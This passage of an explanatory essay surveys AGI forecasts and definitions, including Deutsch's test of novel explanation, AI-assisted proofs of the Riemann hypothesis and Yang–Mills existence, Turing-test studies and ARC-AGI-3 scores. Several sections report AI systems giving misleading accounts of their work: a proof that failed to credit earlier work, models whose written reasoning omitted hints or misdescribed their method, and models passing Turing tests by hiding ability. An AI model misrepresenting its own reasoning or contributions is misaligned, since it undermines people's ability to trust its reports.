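He also predicted in the debate that nobody in their right mind would use such models five years later, in March 2028. At Davos in January 2025, he made a narrower prediction, that within five years they would no longer be the central component of an AI system. The deadline had moved by two years in 22 months, so this sceptical forecast was being pushed back as fast as any of Musk's. It remains open, but language models are still at the centre of the leading systems.

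LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of actions. He therefore has a financial stake in the claim that language models will fall short, just as Altman and Amodei have one in the opposite claim.

### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant agents that a company could employ like an intern. He thought they did not work yet because they could not keep learning, were poor at using computers and lacked several other mental abilities, and he expected fixing these problems to take that long. He considered this forecast optimistic by standards outside San Francisco.

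His reasoning came partly from his experience at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the "first nine" of reliability, and he found that each further nine, to 99 percent and then 99.9, took about as much work as the one before. He had also found coding agents of little use when he wrote nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, because its code was unlike most of the code they were trained on.

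He found agents useful for programming within about two months of an interview in which he said that they didn't work. In a January 2026 post, he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80 percent of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80 percent of it to agents in December. He called it the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades. He gave no new date for AGI in that post, and the abilities he thought agents lacked go well beyond programming.

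The forecasts about AGI in general are all open, while several of the narrower ones have been settled:

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: supercomputer at 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second | 2020 | Miss, two years late |
| Legg: learned proto-AGI | End of 2019 | Miss, about two and a half years late |
| LeCun: text models never learn that the object moves | None | Miss |
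| LeCun: language models no longer central | January 2030 | Open |
| Legg: 50 percent chance of minimal AGI | End of 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis: AGI in two to three years | October 2029 | Open |
| LeCun: human-level AI in about a decade | About 2034 | Open |
| Karpathy: AGI in about a decade | About 2035 | Open |

Legg's two misses were too fast and LeCun's was too slow. None of them tells us much about who will be right about AGI.

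### The case for slow progress after 2026

The case for a later date rests mainly on three abilities that people have and current models may lack.

A new employee is much more useful after six months, because they remember what happened and change how they work. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, and it loses what it picks up during a task unless other software saves it. Legg told Patel in 2023 that models had something like working memory and something like long-term knowledge but nothing in between, and that they would probably need a new design to get this kind of memory. He did not think this would be a major obstacle. He still named continual learning as a weakness in December 2025, according to Video Highlight's machine-written summary *The arrival of AGI*, which is a weak source.

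The best evidence against this argument comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person. Astra can clearly learn within a task, and much of the remaining difficulty came from a lack of memory that ordinary software could supply. But the games are short, so the test doesn't show that a model would be better at a job after six months of doing it.

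**Reliability.** METR's November estimate of about 40 hours is for tasks that a model completes half the time. If the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of human work, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

2<sup>−*t*/40</sup>

This gives 87 percent reliability on tasks that take a working day, but 99 percent only on tasks of about 35 minutes. An employer who needs 99 percent reliability would find such a model much less impressive than the 40-hour figure suggests.

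By the same formula, each extra nine requires a time horizon about ten times as long. The leading estimate rose roughly eightfold between January and November 2026, so one more nine would take about a year at that pace. In about two years, a model could do a day's work with 99.9 percent reliability, much sooner than the decade Karpathy forecast. This estimate is very rough because METR changed its tasks during the year and the pace may not last. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's agents did much worse on its researchers' everyday work.

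Reliability matters less when a computer can check the result. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 99 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer in 44 attempts, and the checker can pick it out. In April 2026 Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he expected AI, by the end of the year, to succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take people years or even decades. There is no comparable automatic check for whether a manager handled a dispute well.

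**Understanding the physical world.** The 2026 results provide the least evidence against this part of the argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a possible framework for quantum gravity among the results that AI helped produce over ten days in November. Both are achievements of abstract reasoning that don't require a model to navigate physical spaces. VentureBeat also notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

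Experiments outside the laboratory test the later forecasts better than another mathematics result would, but there are still few of them. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and that nobody knows whether this problem will resolve itself as models improve.

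Recent progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had generally predicted too little, while company leaders had predicted only slightly too much. But most of the work that can be measured so far is the kind at which AI is improving fastest. LeCun and Karpathy could therefore have underestimated progress on every existing benchmark and still be right that AGI will take until the mid-2030s.

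## Deutsch's test of novel explanation

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks a system is generally intelligent if it can create new explanations, regardless of how many tasks it can do. By this standard, a model could pass every existing benchmark and still not be generally intelligent.

### What makes an explanation good

Deutsch set out the theory behind this standard in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that people create knowledge by noticing a problem, guessing at an explanation, and then looking for faults in the guess through argument and experiment. In his view, observations help people choose between existing guesses, but people don't extract knowledge from them.

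Many guesses can fit the same observations, so Deutsch also requires a good explanation to be hard to vary. This means that changing any of its details would stop it from explaining what it is supposed to.

Deutsch's main example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and makes her return to him for part of every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and nothing grows. The myth accounts for winter, but almost any other story about quarrelling gods would do so as well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm during the Greek winter, they could have said Demeter's grief cools only the land around her.

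The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. Outside the tropics, the height of the midday Sun on the longest and shortest days is

90° − latitude ± 23.4°

At 50 degrees north, the tilt puts the noon sun about 63 degrees above the horizon in June and 17 in December, so level ground gets roughly three times as much sunlight at noon in June. The same tilt means the southern hemisphere must have summer during the northern winter, and if it didn't, nobody could save the explanation by changing a detail.

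### Why Deutsch rejects tests of behaviour

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, but he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. A LessWrong reader objected in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* that probabilistic models, including some neural networks, were a very important advance. The reader was right about the engineering, since today's models are neural networks. But Deutsch's complaint was that nobody understood how a program could create explanations, which is harder to dispute even now.

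Deutsch gave no date for AGI, so his essay contains no forecast to score. He thought only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had.

The essay's main argument is that nobody can specify AGI by listing correct outputs. Programmers can test a temperature converter against a table of right answers. But suppose a customer wants a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to make up most of the matter in the universe. If the customer lists the acceptable explanations in advance, the program can't produce a new one by matching the list.

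Deutsch also objects to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. He argues that a brain cut off from its senses and muscles would still be thinking, so intelligence can't consist only of what a system does in response to its inputs. The test also doesn't show how to build a system that would pass. Deutsch (2019) later added in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that a program doesn't become more like a person just because a judge takes longer to identify it.

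Deutsch cares about where the knowledge in an answer came from. If a chatbot tells a joke that its programmer typed in, the programmer made the joke. The source is much harder to identify for a language model, because it has learned from a large share of everything people have written.

### The exchange in Berlin

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. The company's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by video from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*.

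Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity" and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. A theory of quantum gravity would reconcile general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

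Deutsch put most weight on the choice. He said that people show they are general intelligences "by telling their story" and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. A system that only turns prompts into output would lack this ability, however good the output was.

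Deutsch seems to contradict himself here, because he rejects tests of output, and a solution and a story are both outputs. The best way to reconcile these positions is to treat GPT-8's achievement as evidence of general intelligence instead of a definition of it. If nobody had solved quantum gravity before, the solution couldn't have come from the training data. The story would then help people judge whether the model had created the solution or a person had supplied the decisive idea.

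The test is much firmer than Altman's later promise of a system that he would call AGI, because physicists would judge the theory. No model has passed the test. AI helped produce a possible framework for quantum gravity in November 2026, but the framework is not a solution.

### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed two similar tests. In one, developers would train a model only on what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

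By 1911 Einstein had special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same. He had calculated how much the Sun bends starlight, but got only about half the correct value. He did not yet have the central idea that matter curves space and time. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. A model that found the right equations could explain Mercury's extra turning and correct Einstein's starlight calculation.

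Physicists already know the answer to this test, so they could grade it quickly, unlike a proposed theory of quantum gravity. The explanation would still be new to the model. It would be difficult to keep later physics out of the training data, and a single misdated textbook or a hint from someone who knows the answer could give it away.

Some researchers have trained models on old texts, though not to run Deutsch's test. In December 2025 a group based at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models for studying history. One of them learned only from texts up to 1913. Each was trained on about 80 billion tokens, whereas Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, some of which are the same size, on 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. Ranke-4B's failure to discover relativity is therefore no evidence about what a leading model could do with the same knowledge.

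Hassabis's other test is whether an AI can pose a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. He considers this harder than proving one. A computer can generate endless true or plausible statements about numbers, but hardly any would occupy mathematicians for a century. The test is therefore slow to judge. Bernhard Riemann published his conjecture in 1859, and it took decades to become famous as one of the great problems in mathematics.

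### Four conditions

Deutsch has not published a checklist, and he would probably object that no checklist can define intelligence. But his writings and the Berlin exchange suggest four conditions for a convincing case:

- The system chose the problem itself.
- It produced a new explanation, and not only a new result.
- The explanation is hard to vary.
- The system can give a truthful account of how it chose the problem and found the explanation.

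The most impressive AI results of 2026 meet these conditions only in part.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have a good formula, li(*x*), for estimating how many primes lie below a number *x*. The hypothesis limits how far this estimate can be from the true count, π(*x*). Except when *x* is small, it implies that

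|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln *x* / 8π

where the π on the right is the ordinary number 3.14. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. The actual error there is only about 38,000.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, with a short note. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, endorsed the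 proof on 21 November.

**Choice of problem.** Claude did not choose this problem. Alpöge had been interested in it since he was a student, and another member of Anthropic's staff had told Claude to attempt it earlier in the year. That attempt failed, but Anthropic reported that Claude had unexpectedly made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Turning a failed attempt into a smaller useful result is a modest form of choosing a problem, but a person had set the direction.

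**New explanation.** The proof contains at least one striking new idea. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He counted the solutions of an equation by building a function that is zero at every solution, *m* times over. A function of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions *N* satisfies

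*N* ≤ *d* / *m*

The more often each zero repeats, the tighter the limit. But repeated zeros depend on differentiation, and nobody knew a good equivalent for whole numbers. In the note quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes a replacement that uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link replaces one repetition. Ideas from a simpler setting had led Alpöge and Claude to consider such chains, and Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length. For primes up to a size *X*, the chain has √*X* links, so primes up to a trillion need a million links.

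This sounds like the start of an explanation, but other mathematicians can't yet follow it. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

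The lack of an explanation matters a great deal here because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof mainly to learn why it was true. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that proving it would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may well contain one of these, but nobody has yet managed to extract it.

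**Hard to vary.** A computer-checked proof can be easy to vary even though one wrong step can ruin it, because it may contain long detours that can be removed without making it invalid. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify this one massively, and Deutsch's requirement applies better to whatever short argument remains. If the chain of theta lifts turns out to be essential, and to work only at about that length, it would be a very good candidate for a hard-to-vary explanation.

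The published account of how the proof was found comes from Alpöge rather than Claude. He says that he guided the work to the right setting and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine concludes that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October, so some of the ideas came from another company's model.

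An earlier proof by OpenAI's model, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be a better example of an AI explanation. This hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and limits the error in the prime estimate less tightly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". If people can understand an argument and use it elsewhere, it probably explains something.

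### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first Yang–Mills theory in 1954, according to the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) in *Yang-Mills Exists*. Physicists use such theories to describe the strong nuclear force, and their approximate calculations agree well with experiments. But nobody had proved that an exact, self-consistent quantum version exists in three dimensions of space and one of time.

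OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of this in October 2026. It gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee withheld the proof while checking whether it established what OpenAI had announced, and released the remaining material on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the original formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

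The weakness of the first theorem shows why Lean alone can't settle Deutsch's question. The proof was valid, but the theorem still allowed the theory to be something else, much as the Greek myth allows for other gods. Experts had to notice this and rule out the alternatives.

The proof also does poorly on the other conditions. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize for the problem since 2000, so the model did not discover that it was worth solving. The proof shows that a theory physicists already used is sound, but it doesn't replace that theory with a better one. It also leaves open why the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. This question, known as the mass gap, is the part of the prize problem closest to a physical question.

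Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. This is a serious problem for the fourth condition, because Deutsch's test depends on knowing how much of the knowledge was new. Omitting the sources of important ideas makes the model's contribution look larger than it was.

### Fifty calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the difference between calculating and explaining. The researchers asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Each had an answer that a computer could check but nobody could easily guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

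GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without access to the web, each model solved 46, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions.

They describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher adapts a known method to a new case. In one problem, the task is to redo a published calculation about black holes in four dimensions instead of five, which gives a new answer but relies on the same explanation.

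The problem that Astra failed instead gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No model solved it. Solving it is closer to what Deutsch means by guessing an explanation, because the solver has to work backwards from what happened to a rule that could have caused it. But it is only one problem, and its solution relied partly on a play on words, so the failure is weak evidence of a general inability.

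Chandra and colleagues also say that, in their experience, agents asked for new research questions concentrate on details that physicists find uninteresting. The agents are also poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. The byproduct of Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is a partial exception. They acknowledge that these are impressions, but the impressions fit the fact that agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October.

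| Condition | Riemann hypothesis | Yang–Mills existence | TheoPhysEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| System chose the problem | No | No | No |
| New explanation | Probably, but experts can't yet follow it | New proof of an existing theory's soundness | No, known methods |
| Hard to vary | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Does not apply |
| Truthful account of origin | Only from the human partner | Incomplete, with earlier work not credited | Not tested |

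### Most people would fail

One objection to the test is that ordinary people have general intelligence but could not solve quantum gravity. Deutsch anticipated this objection in 2012, when he wrote that a program able to explain dark matter would presumably be an AGI "and then some". Solving such a problem would show general intelligence, but a system could be generally intelligent without solving it.

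He also thinks that everyone creates explanations all the time. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that children can't simply copy other people's ideas, because they see only behaviour and have to guess the meaning behind it. On this view, a child working out what a word means uses the same ability as Einstein did.

This reply preserves the theory but makes the test less useful for scoring forecasts. AGI could exist without having solved quantum gravity, so by the end of 2026 the Berlin test could confirm Altman's latest forecast but not refute it. A test based on what children do would be fairer, but hard to design for a model that has already read millions of explanations of ordinary life.

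The requirement to choose the problem also seems too strict. In 1939 the student George Dantzig arrived late to a statistics class at Berkeley, copied two famous open problems from the board and solved them, thinking they were homework. No one would say that his solutions showed less intelligence because he had not chosen the problems.

Deutsch would probably answer that Dantzig could have refused. He argues in the 2019 essay that an AGI must be able to disobey. Developers train their models to do what users ask, so a model might never choose its own problems even if it could. One could test for this ability by giving a model a large computing budget but no task, and asking experts to judge what it worked on. The result would still depend partly on how the developer had trained the model.

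### Recognition can take decades

A new explanation may be right long before anyone can tell. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists did not accept this until the 1960s. A theory of quantum gravity could take even longer to confirm, because its clearest effects should appear at energies about a thousand trillion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach.

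Deutsch can answer part of this. He holds that no theory is ever finally proved, and that people should judge an explanation by whether it survives criticism better than its rivals. Physicists could therefore accept an AI's theory provisionally, without waiting for a decisive experiment. But a provisional verdict may come after a forecast's deadline, or change later. In mathematics, Lean can confirm a proof within a day, but judging what the proof explains takes much longer.

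### Great discoveries without ordinary skills

A model might one day satisfy all four conditions in physics and still be unable to run a shop. Williams raises the similar possibility that current models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Such a system would not be AGI by the usual definition.

Deutsch doesn't expect this to happen. He argues that the ability to create explanations is universal, so anything that has it can understand whatever can be understood, given enough time and memory. A system that explained quantum gravity could also work out why its shop was losing customers, though it might be slow at first.

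Future systems could prove Deutsch's prediction wrong. The uneven abilities of current models don't disprove it, because none of these models clearly meets his conditions. He could take the unevenness as a sign that they are not creating explanations in his sense. But if a model chose a deep problem, explained it, and still could not learn ordinary work after a fair chance, he would have to give up the claim that one ability underlies all the others.

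### A story that doesn't match the process

The fourth condition may be the weakest, because language models are very good at producing plausible stories. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. In another experiment that year, they put hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

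Mathematicians already judge a proof separately from how it was found. Akiyama (2026), in *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, used several models to prove a result about networks and stressed that its correctness depends on proof checking, "not on a model's account of its reasoning". Akiyama could say roughly which models had worked on which stages, but could not attribute each step.

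People's accounts of their discoveries aren't fully reliable either. August Kekulé published the ring structure of benzene in 1865, and 25 years later he said it had come to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Historians still disagree about whether to believe him, but he deserves credit for the structure either way.

Deutsch's own method suggests treating a model's story as another guess to try to refute. This is easier with a model than with Kekulé because the developer can keep every draft and rerun the work. For example, Anthropic could give Claude the same starting point without Alpöge's guidance and count how often it still suggests a chain of √*X* theta lifts. If it often did, Alpöge's claim that Claude supplied this idea would be much stronger.

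## Definitions of AGI with a score or a threshold

Deutsch's test depends on experts agreeing that an explanation is new and good, which can take decades. Other criteria for AGI rely mostly on a number, such as how often a machine fools a judge or how many freelance projects it completes. Models met one of these criteria in 2025, but even the best models still fall short of others.

### The imitation game

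Alan Turing proposed the oldest of these criteria in 1950. In his imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine. Both claim to be human, and the judge has to pick the person. If judges can't do this reliably, the machine passes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran five-minute games with 284 students and online volunteers. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, far more often than chance. With only minimal instructions, that fell to 36 percent. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added 15-minute games, in which GPT-5 won 59 percent of the time.

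The test's main weakness is that judges made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Judges who picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something were right more often than most, so to pass, a model has to hide some of its ability. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is.

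A stricter trial, reported in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), had the opposite result. It set no time limit and, as Turing had proposed, compared the results with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, but identified the man in only 16 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. Their data give this little support, since longer games were not significantly more accurate and the average game against the machine lasted only 14 minutes. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model and had been instructed to write formally. These two experiments don't show how a current model with better instructions would do without a time limit.

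### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's scale, which Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023), grades performance and generality separately. A chess program can be superhuman at one task and have no generality at all. For general systems, the levels depend on how the AI compares with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
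|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI. "Competent" is closest to what most people mean by AGI.

The scale makes disagreements clearer by showing when one person means "competent" and another means "expert". But it came without a list of tasks, so nobody can use it to judge whether a forecast came true. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a framework to fill part of this gap. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares an AI's results on each with those of a representative sample of adults.

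The 2026 framework compares an AI with adults in general, while the 2023 levels compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. An AI could therefore reach the human median much sooner under the 2026 framework, because the median adult can't do calculus, for example.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its score covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests, and each ability is worth 10 percent of the total. Physical skills are not included. A system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

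| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories because it could not do tasks such as summarising the end of a novel that a user had shown it the day before. In August 2026 the definition's official website still listed scores for only these two models, so current models have no official score.

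The score has a low ceiling in some areas. GPT-5 already had the full ten points in mathematics, where the hardest sample questions cover calculus and competition problems. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. This makes sense for a definition based on a well-educated adult, but the mathematical advances of 2026 would not raise the total.

Human tests also may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test can give repeatable results without being valid for AI. People who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, so a short vocabulary test indicates something about a person's reasoning. For a model trained on much of the internet, a high score may show only that it knows many words.

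Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, used the score to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought that long-term memory would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. This forecast is easier to check than most forecasts of AGI, but checking it will require someone to run the tests.

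### Averaging abilities or requiring all of them

An AI could average 90 percent across the ten abilities, which seems close to AGI, and still be unable to hold an office job. Suppose it scores 100 percent on nine of them and zero on storing long-term memories. As an office assistant, it could learn on Monday the names of its colleagues, how the company formats invoices, and that one client must never be phoned before noon. By Tuesday it would have forgotten all of this, and it would have to relearn it every day.

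Similarly, after brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore proposes giving more weight to the weakest abilities. For ten scores *s*, he uses the generalised mean

((*s*₁<sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*₁₀<sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

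When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give low scores more influence. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and becomes the harmonic mean at −1. As *p* falls without limit, only the lowest score matters. The choice makes little difference for a balanced system and a very large one for an uneven system:

| Rule | Nine at 100%, one at 0% | Nine at 100%, one at 10% | All ten at 90% |
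|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 79% | 90% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Fourati averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent, compared with 58 percent in the first version of the definition. The 24 percent is partly arbitrary because he replaces a score of zero with one millionth to make the calculation work. Using one thousandth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to 31 percent without any improvement in the model's memory.

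Requiring every ability is also a problem, because a deaf person would still have general intelligence despite scoring close to zero on hearing. A sensible rule would set a minimum only for essential abilities, such as learning and reasoning, but people would then have to agree on which abilities are essential.

Averaging scores across abilities is misleading mainly as a measure of progress. It made GPT-5 look more than halfway to AGI when the hardest part might still have been missing. Averaging matters less for deciding whether AGI has arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100 percent, which no system can reach with a gap in any ability, and they warn that the total can hide a serious weakness. Even Khoja's threshold of 95 percent requires at least 50 percent on each of the ten abilities, because perfect scores on the other nine add up to only 90 points.

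### Metaculus's conditions

The forecasting platform Metaculus combines an average with a minimum. Its main question on general AI requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can also send images and audio
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using a robot body
- average 90 percent on a large exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75 percent in each
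- solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

Models have been good enough at the exam for some time, and current ones should be able to solve the programming problems. The two-hour conversation is much longer than any game in the published trials described above, and there seems to be no public demonstration of a general AI system building the car. Because of the robotics condition, "AGI" could therefore arrive years after AI can do almost all office work.

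An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a system to pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver medal, score 90 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. According to Temtsin and colleagues, a chatbot had to fool half the judges in a three-player game to win the silver medal.

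The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. This was a reasonable way to prevent memorisation when Metaculus wrote the question, but today's models are trained on so much of the internet that their data almost certainly includes more than ten. A model that proves new theorems could therefore fail the condition because of its training data.

### ARC-AGI and the perfect score of August 2026

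The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It therefore designs its tests to measure learning instead of knowledge. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and GPT-5.5 solved 85 percent of them about a year later.

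ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. An AI beats the test by matching people's efficiency, measured in moves, on private games it has never seen, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best models scored below 1 percent in March 2026. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

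In August, NVIDIA announced a score of 100 percent for its agent, AVO, which completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. AVO used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30 percent in ARC Prize's own test. AVO added a lasting memory and a supervising program that redirected the model when it got stuck.

According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), Chollet replied within hours that a perfect score on the public games was not a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and compared it to finishing a video game's tutorial. It was the third perfect score on the public games in six weeks, and all three used the same underlying model. NVIDIA later edited its announcement to distinguish the public games from the private ones.

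Chollet was right about the rules. Developers can study the public games and adjust an agent until it wins, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 342 published recordings of people playing them. The result was still informative because NVIDIA had built AVO to optimise code for its chips, so the same agent design worked on two very different problems. The jump from 30 to 100 percent also suggests that much of what Opus 5 lacked was memory, though the two tests differed in too many ways to say how much. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation, since it too came close to a perfect score only when software preserved its reasoning.

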